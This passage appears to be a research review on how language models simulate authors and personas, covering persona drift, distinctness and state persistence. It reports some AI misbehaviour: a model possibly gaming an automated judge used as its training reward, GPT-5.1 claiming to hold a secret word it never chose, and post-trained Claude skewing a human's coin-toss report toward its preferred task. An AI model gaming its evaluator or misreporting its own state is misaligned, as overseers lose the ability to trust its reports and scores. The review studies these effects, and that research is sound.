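p(x | c) = Σ_a Σ_k p(x | c, a, k) p(a, k | c)

If an author gives every character the same voice and ignores what each of them knows, p(x | c, a, k) is the same for every k, and modelling the character doesn't help. Modelling characters therefore improves prediction only as far as their authors distinguished them. If the narrator of a detective novel calls the hero a genius but the author can invent only weak deductions, a good model will predict weak deductions.

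Roland and So take a similar distinction from the literary theorist James Phelan. Readers treat characters as people with their own goals, but also know that an author invented them for a purpose. These two ways of seeing a character can favour different continuations. A real Aldo might avoid the subject of the surveyor for a week, but a storyteller with one page left needs the secret to come out. Nearly all of the passages where novels had helped BERT most were turning points or other high-stakes moments. Roland and So interpret this as a sign of an author who pays attention to important situations. But popular novels are full of such moments, so the finding may be due more to the novels than to the network.

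Zhang tested this more directly by changing only the role in the instructions. If a model playing a character adopts that character's limited view, it should reveal fewer hidden facts than a model writing the scene from outside.

| Role given to the model | Speech in an unknown language | Speech out of earshot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The character | 82 points | 87 points |
| The author, writing the character's line | 76 points | 81 points |
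| A narrator describing the scene | 95 points | 97 points |

The models revealed slightly more of what the character couldn't observe when writing as the character than when writing as the author. Zhang suggests that in both cases they continue the scene from an all-seeing point of view, as fiction writers often do when they translate foreign speech for the reader or report what a character failed to notice. The leaks stopped when Zhang gave the models only what the character could observe.

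Zhang's result is evidence against the idea that a model takes on a character's point of view when told to play one. But it is hardly evidence that the model simulates a competent author, because such an author wouldn't let a character repeat a conversation in a language they don't speak. The models seem to have failed at both tasks for the same reason. Zhang measured only the models' replies, so the models may still have represented each character separately, as Sofroniew and colleagues found for the emotions of two speakers.

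It may be best to think of a character as part of what a simulated author produces. The author's habits, such as conveying feelings through objects like cups and folders, shape the whole story, while each character's aims and knowledge shape what that character says and does. This fits the finding that characters in human plays differ but stay within their author's range. Researchers could test this view in a base model by changing the model's representation of the author and checking whether the style changes while Aldo still keeps his secret.

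### Training a model on Lu Xun

Essays usually don't require separating a character from the author, and one person may have written many volumes of them. In *Beyond Profile*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 638 essays by Lu Xun, a Chinese writer known for his social criticism, to build CharacterBot, a model meant to reproduce his opinions as well as his style.

They started from a post-trained Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights and trained it to predict the text of Lu Xun's essays, along with third-person versions in which Lu Xun "points out" or "discusses" something, to make clear that the opinions are his. Then they trained it on three tasks that GPT-4o generated from the essays: answering multiple-choice questions about his views, answering open questions addressed to him, and rewriting plain sentences in his style. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, scored the answers to the open questions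 from 1 to 5 and the rewritten sentences from 0 to 1.

| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Opinions in open answers | Style of open answers | Style of rewritten sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before this training | 78.7% | 2.83 | 2.82 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 3.21 | 2.54 | 0.47 |
| CharacterBot | 88.0% | 3.21 | 2.89 | 0.94 |

CharacterBot was far better than the others at rewriting sentences. Its opinions in open-ended answers were better than its base model's but only as good as those of GPT-4o, which had no special training on Lu Xun. Two human judges, however, rated CharacterBot's opinions higher, at 3.76 against 3.49 for GPT-4o.

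Without the third-person versions, the style score for open answers fell from 2.89 to 2.54. In the work on Synthetic Persona Pretraining, however, third-person comments alone had little effect. Descriptions of someone's views may be more useful alongside that person's own words.

One multiple-choice question is about why Chinese literature has not progressed. CharacterBot correctly chose the absence of a real revolution, while GPT-4o chose the influence of old-fashioned writers. Lu Xun could plausibly have thought that too, but in the essay he blames the lack of a revolution. The researchers had told GPT-4o, which wrote the questions, to base each one directly on an essay and avoid extrapolation, and CharacterBot had trained on those same essays. The scores therefore show how well CharacterBot learned what Lu Xun had already said.

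### Prompting compared with further training

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested imitations of 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Writers with degrees from leading American creative-writing programmes wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in each author's style. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same when given instructions and examples. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also trained a copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works.

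Readers then saw a human-written excerpt and a generated one side by side, without knowing which was which. They chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written. The readers were 28 experts, who had the same training as the writers, and 516 college-educated general readers.

The study reports odds ratios, which compare the odds that a reader picks the model's excerpt with the odds that they pick the human's. For style, the ratio among experts was 0.16 with prompting and 8.16 after training on the author's work. The table converts the ratios into approximate percentages.

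| Readers and method | Chose the model for style | Chose the model for quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts, prompting | 29% | 27% |
| Experts, training on the author | 74% | 58% |
| General readers, prompting | 51% | 57% |
| General readers, training on the author | 80% | 70% |

Training models on an author's work reversed the experts' preference. A detection program flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written, but only 3% of those from the specially trained models. The amount of text by an author made little difference. This would make sense if the training mainly suppressed the assistant's usual voice and brought out a style the model could already produce. But a 450-word excerpt may not require much training data.

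The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since prompting involved three models and 50 authors while the further training involved one model and 30 authors. The human competitors were also imitators, so a reader's preference for the model's version of Atwood over a graduate's doesn't show that the model's version could pass for a page by Atwood.

### Copying a manner and predicting a conclusion

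Chakrabarty and colleagues gave the human writers and the models detailed instructions about the content of each excerpt, so the readers judged only how well each could write a given scene in an author's style. Neither this study nor CharacterBot, whose questions stayed close to the essays, tested whether a model could predict an author's opinion on a new subject.

Wu and colleagues trained models to imitate comments, and the models got people's tone right but often got their opinions wrong. Similarly, a model's ability to name an author from a writing sample doesn't show that it can predict the author's arguments.

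The small network that Joshi and colleagues trained on arithmetic is a more encouraging precedent, because it predicted an agent's unknown opinions from those of similar agents. The same method would assign an essayist the opinions of similar essayists. That is a sensible guess, but it could miss a columnist's disagreements with her allies, which are often why people read her.

Researchers could run a proper test with the columnist who visited four "learning hubs". Suppose her city proposes to replace its museum guides with an app, a subject she has never discussed. Researchers would give a model her earlier columns and have it predict her position and her main reason before she publishes. They would then have the model predict her view again from columns by someone else who shares her politics, to see how much her own columns add. They should also have the model state its prediction in plain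 words, because a good imitation of her deadpan style could make the wrong conclusion sound like hers.

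## Whether simulated people stay distinct

Suppose a model continues the rent-control thread for another forty comments. By the end, dockside_dan and Okafor may sound the same. Or Dan may still sound nothing like Okafor but have become a different person, such as a letting agent with six flats and perfect punctuation. Or he may still have two flats and write in fragments, but now support the cap because Okafor kept arguing with him. A simulation can avoid any one of these failures and still have the others. Researchers therefore need separate tests of whether simulated speakers differ, whether each stays the same over time, and whether each keeps an opinion when others disagree. Most published tests used post-trained models, so it is often unclear whether a failure comes from prediction or from later training.

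### Forty-three personas on a social network

In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) built a simulated social network whose members wrote posts and commented on each other's. They took the personas from Moltbook, a real social platform for AI agents. Each member's prompt contained a name, a short biography and up to five posts from the original account. They rotated the personas among five post-trained models with 20 to 32 billion weights each, so different models played the same persona. The 214 simulations produced 145,090 posts and comments.

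The researchers then trained a simple classifier to identify the persona behind a single text from its words and letter sequences. It was right 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for random guessing among 43 personas, so the models had not merged everyone into a single voice. Some models kept their personas further apart than others. When each model had its own classifier, accuracy was 50.8% for Gemma-4-31B but only 22.3% for Qwen3-32B. The study has no human comparison, and a classifier might also struggle to tell 43 real people apart from one comment each, so we can't say whether the simulated people differed less than real ones do.

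The underlying model was much easier to identify. A similar classifier identified the correct model for 92% of texts, and for 90% when it had not been trained on the personas. Choosing among five models is easier than choosing among 43 personas, but Roytburg and Ippolito also made a comparison that avoids this problem. They averaged the texts for each combination of model and persona, then looked for the most similar other combination. In 92% of cases, it was the same model with a different persona. GLM-4's personas tended to use "beautifully captures" and "resonates deeply", while Gemma's tended to use "stop trying" and "fancy way".

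The underlying model also affected how other members responded. In networks with four models, the model accounted for 31.7% of the variation in how many comments a member received per post, and the persona for 5.6%. Posts by gpt-oss-20b attracted the most comments, whichever persona it was playing. The model's identity added almost nothing to the prediction of comment counts once the researchers controlled for the posts' length and vocabulary, so the other members were evidently reacting to how gpt-oss wrote.

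### Voice or topic

The persona classifier could do well by recognising topics or languages rather than voices. One persona analyses the economics of AI agents, another audits code for security holes, and a few write in languages other than English. Its training and test texts also came from the same simulations, so it could learn what each persona had been talking about there.

Roytburg and Ippolito provide some evidence on whether simulated people stay distinct. They combined all the posts that one member made in one simulation and tried several ways of representing them, including one designed to capture style and ignore subject matter.

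| What the classifier could use | Identified the model | Identified the persona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words and word pairs | 80% | 73% |
| Meaning | 79% | 83% |
| Style | 76% | 22% |

The persona scores are higher than 32.6% because each decision used many posts instead of one. The style representation identified the model almost as well as the others did, so it isn't just a poor representation. The personas therefore seem to have differed mostly in what they wrote about, while the models differed mostly in style. But 22% is more than nine times the rate for random guessing, so the personas may have had some individual style too.

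*How to Model AI Agents as Personas?* (2026), which also used material from Moltbook, reports that a program matched 33 of 44 simulated messages to the right persona. In one case it mistakenly attributed a message by the "Degen Trader" to the "Chaos Agent" because both use the vocabulary of risk, so this test, too, evidently depended partly on subject matter.

Interests are part of a persona, so differences in topic are some evidence that the personas are distinct. But they do little to distinguish Dan from Okafor in the rent-control thread, where both are discussing the same thing. A test closer to that situation would have all 43 personas comment on one post.

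### Similar answers from many models

Simulated people may also become alike wherever their descriptions leave the model free to choose. If Dan and Okafor each needed a metaphor about time, nothing in the thread would suggest what either would say, and the model might give them both the same one. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found a lot of repetition in ordinary chatbot answers. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of 25 models, then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical meanings.

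When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity among its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. In the study's best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and their answers seemed to form two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers.

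Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed these results and concluded that they don't establish the effect. Answers to unrelated requests are a poor baseline, because two answers to the same request share a subject and a format even when their ideas differ. They found that pairs of answers to the same request with different ideas typically have a similarity of about 0.7, and that between 20% and 32% of them exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains unexplained. We don't know whether people would repeat each other less, because there are no human answers to the same requests for comparison.

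The metaphors also looked different when Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new ones from 15 models. About 80% compared time to a river and 14% to a weaver. Other comparisons included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher, and some answers offered more than one. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

Even if the hivemind were well established, it would be only indirect evidence about personas. Jiang and colleagues didn't ask the models to simulate anyone, so fifty answers from one chatbot came from one character, the Assistant, and we would expect some repetition. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. Describing a person also changes the prompt, so it might have a similar effect, although the results from the social network suggest that it would change the subject matter more than the style.

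### Persona drift

A speaker who is distinctive at the start of a conversation may not stay that way. Li and colleagues (2024) made the first widely cited measurement of persona drift by having LLaMA-2-70B talk to itself. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) recounts that they found significant drift within eight rounds. They suspected that the description at the start of the prompt loses influence as it becomes a smaller part of a growing context. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites later work by Robinette and colleagues (2026), who found that models with several different designs follow their instructions less well as a conversation gets longer. It adds that post-training may make drift worse by rewarding agreeable replies.

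Drift could also occur in a model that forgets nothing. Sampling will occasionally give Dan an uncharacteristic line, such as a polite concession. The model then treats that line as evidence about him, which makes another concession more likely. Shanahan and colleagues describe the same process in terms of roles. A prompt can describe a role only briefly, and the conversation adds to that description and may overwrite it.

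More recently, Lu and colleagues measured drift in the Assistant persona of three models. They ran 100 conversations on each kind of subject, each up to 15 turns long, with another model playing the user. The models' activations stayed within the Assistant's usual range when the conversation was about coding or writing. They moved far outside it when the user was working through emotional problems or asking philosophical questions about AI and self-awareness. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user. But developers train models to be the Assistant, so we can't tell from these results how stable a persona like Dan's would be.

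### Training a model to stay in character

Some personas disappear after a turn or two. A simulated patient with depression may become cheerful as soon as a therapist offers advice. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) partly blame post-training, because it pushes models towards a cheerful, helpful manner. They developed three measures of consistency and used one of them to train a model to stay in character.

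All three measures use another language model as a judge. J(x, y) is 1 if the judge finds y consistent with x, and 0 if it doesn't. If P is the description of the persona and r₁, r₂, …, r_T are its lines, the first two measures are

C_description = (1/T) Σ_t J(P, r_t)

C_lines = (1/(T − 1)) Σ_{t≥2} min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)

C_description is the share of lines that fit the description. C_lines is the share that fit everything the speaker has already said, so a line that contradicts even one earlier line scores 0. For the third measure, the judge uses only the dialogue so far to answer questions about the speaker, such as whether they feel comfortable in crowds. The score is the share of answers that match the description.

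The team tested small post-trained models in conversations of 10 to 60 turns. The models played a student with a preferred way of learning, a therapy patient, and a partner in casual conversation. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 before the new training.

| Role | Lines fit the description | Lines fit earlier lines | Answers fit the description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
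| Student | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Patient | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Conversation partner | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

The model playing the conversation partner hardly ever contradicted itself, but more than a third of its lines didn't fit its assigned persona. It had apparently replaced that persona with another and stayed consistent with the new one. A test that checked only for contradictions would have missed the mismatch.

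Abdulhai and colleagues then trained this model by reinforcement learning on whole conversations, rewarding each line that the judge found consistent with the description. C_description rose by 20.6% for the student, 37.6% for the patient and 58.5% for the conversation partner. These are relative gains, since adding 0.585 to 0.62 would exceed the maximum of 1. The scores stayed high in longer conversations. Two other training methods, one of which imitated example conversations, did less well.

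An automated judge supplied both the training reward and the scores afterwards, so the model may have learned to produce what the judge scores highly. On average, the judge agreed with human raters about 80% of the time, but in casual conversations it agreed with them on the third measure only half the time. The human raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. People who read ten conversations from the trained model also found it more consistent.

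A patient who says "I feel hopeless" in every turn would get a perfect score. The researchers acknowledge that real people change their minds and that their method may penalise a reasonable change, such as a patient who slowly gets better. A high score also doesn't show that simulated people are distinct, because a hundred simulated patients could all fit their descriptions and still express their hopelessness in the same words.

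### Characters that are never fully decided

A description leaves some facts about a person open, and in Shanahan and colleagues' view, the model doesn't settle them in advance. They compare a chatbot to an improvising actor rather than one who has studied a part. They use "superposition" to mean a probability distribution over all the characters that still fit the text. The character the chatbot is playing is like the undecided object in their game of twenty questions. Similarly, whether Dan has children may be undecided until a comment mentions them.

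A predictor can correctly leave details open when the text leaves them open too. Some details about both Dan and Okafor can be unsettled while the two still differ in everything the thread has established about them.

An ideal player who decides nothing in advance gives the same pattern of answers as one who picks a number at the start. Suppose a player claims to be thinking of a number from 1 to 10, and someone asks whether it is 3. A player who has picked a number at random will say yes with probability 1/10, and a player who hasn't picked one can do the same. If the answer is no and the next guess is 7, the second player should say yes with probability 1/9, because nine numbers remain. The probability that this player says no to 3 and then yes to 7 is 9/10 × 1/9 = 1/10, the same as for the first player. Only a special test, such as regenerating the final answer, can tell the two apart.

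Real models often match neither. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, gave 17 models the number game, asking about one number in each conversation and repeating every question 200 times. For each model, they added up the rates of yes answers for the ten numbers. The total should be 1 for a player who has chosen a number and for an ideal player who hasn't. It was below 0.05 for 11 of the models, which almost always answered no. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085, but this seems to have been luck, because its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and almost zero when it was 1 to 40.

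Huang and colleagues think these models were judging each guess separately, and any single guess is probably wrong. The models were not remembering a number or simulating someone who was. If a model also treated each of Dan's replies separately, each reply might be plausible by itself, but together they might not fit any one person.

In a longer game, two models had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects on properties such as size, weight and hardness. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, and GPT-4o did so in 86.5% of them. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models not having settled on an object. When they told GPT-4o which object it was at every step, it still contradicted itself in 79% of games. Many of the contradictions must therefore have come from mistakes in comparing objects.

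Those models date from 2024, but the problem persists. For *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) played five number-guessing games with ChatGPT Voice in November 2026. The chatbot claimed to have chosen a five-digit number, and after each guess it had to say how many digits were correct and whether they were in the right place. It contradicted itself in all five games, starting between the fourth and seventh turns. At the end, it either gave a number that conflicted with most of its answers or said that it had forgotten the number.

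They also calculated that a player without a number still contradicts itself in 12% of games if it takes proper account of its earlier answers on 95% of turns and ignores them on the rest. A simulated person in a long conversation accumulates far more facts than a number game does, so even a low error rate will eventually produce a contradiction.

Kocakir and Ugurdag argue that a standard chatbot can't hold a number it hasn't written down, because its stored activations depend entirely on the text and an unwritten decision leaves no trace. This is correct for a random choice, but a network could always arrive at the same number after the same words and keep it in its activations. GPT-4o showed some tendency to do this. When Huang and colleagues made its sampling less random, its answer was yes to 7 about 90% of the time, yes to 6 about 9%, and almost never yes to anything else. A model could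 keep a character consistent in the same way, by choosing the most typical landlord every time. Dan would then be consistent, but also very similar to every other simulated landlord.

A private place for notes solves the problem more directly. Shanahan and colleagues noted in 2023 that a chatbot could record its object in a hidden monologue. Many current models reason privately before answering, and some keep that reasoning from one turn to the next. They could use it to record a number, or that Dan has two daughters, but this helps only if they do it. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), GPT-5.1 wrote that it was thinking of a five-letter word and that the word contained no A. When the user asked it to be honest, it replied that there was no word. That is probably true, although a model could also have learned to give this reply from articles about language models.

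### Opponents who converge

In 2024, Taubenfeld and colleagues reported that simulated debaters tended to drift towards the underlying model's own leanings. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes debates among a simulated Democrat, a simulated Republican and a neutral participant. The Democrats and the neutral participants ended close to where they had started, but the Republicans consistently moved towards the Democrats' positions. When the debates used DeepSeek-R1, the participants hardly differed even at the start.

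If the debaters were simply open to persuasion, we might expect both sides to move. The one-sided movement suggests that the model has a default position closer to the Democrats', and that its characters tend to return to it. The paper suggests that Democratic views may be more common in the training data. The simulated Democrats may also have argued better, which would produce the same result without any default. Real people sometimes change their minds in debates too, so we need a human comparison to judge how much movement is too much.

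Telling characters to disagree may not keep them distinct. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* cites a finding by Baltaji and colleagues (2024) that instructions encouraging debate made personas less stable. Models also tend to copy the other speaker's style. Blevins and colleagues found this even in base models, so some convergence probably comes from prediction. But copying a partner's words would move both sides toward each other, and in the political debates only one side moved.

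### A coin that favours the Assistant

Marks and colleagues ran an experiment on both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its base model, so it can show whether a default position comes from pretraining or post-training, which the debates can't. They wrote a message in which a human offers the Assistant one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the Assistant has to work out the chance of rolling a total of 7 with two dice, and if it lands tails, the Assistant has to write a program to calculate how much poison to put in a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the human reports the result, and the model has to continue it.

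Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Marks and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 combinations of five tasks that Claude prefers and five that it avoids, changing which task went with heads. Claude consistently gave a higher probability to the result that led to the task it prefers. The base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%, which is correct for a fair coin.

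The unfinished sentence belongs to the human, which suggests that post-training can affect speakers other than the Assistant. Developers train the Assistant's replies, and the human in the message has no reason to report a false result, yet the Assistant's preferences have changed what the human says. One possible explanation is what Marks and colleagues call "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits become more likely in everything the model writes, perhaps including every character's lines. Alternatively, the model may have learned to predict situations that turn out as the Assistant would like, or the network may have acquired its own preferences that match the Assistant's.

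Leakage could explain why simulated Republicans move in one direction, and why a model's style remains recognisable whichever persona it plays. But models also differ in their pretraining data, and neither study included base models for comparison. The coin experiment may only show that post-training taught Claude to steer any text away from serious harm. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude the beginning of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no conversation around it, Claude always changed the subject. If this explains the coin result, the experiment is weak evidence about whether Claude would also soften Dan's opinion of rent caps.
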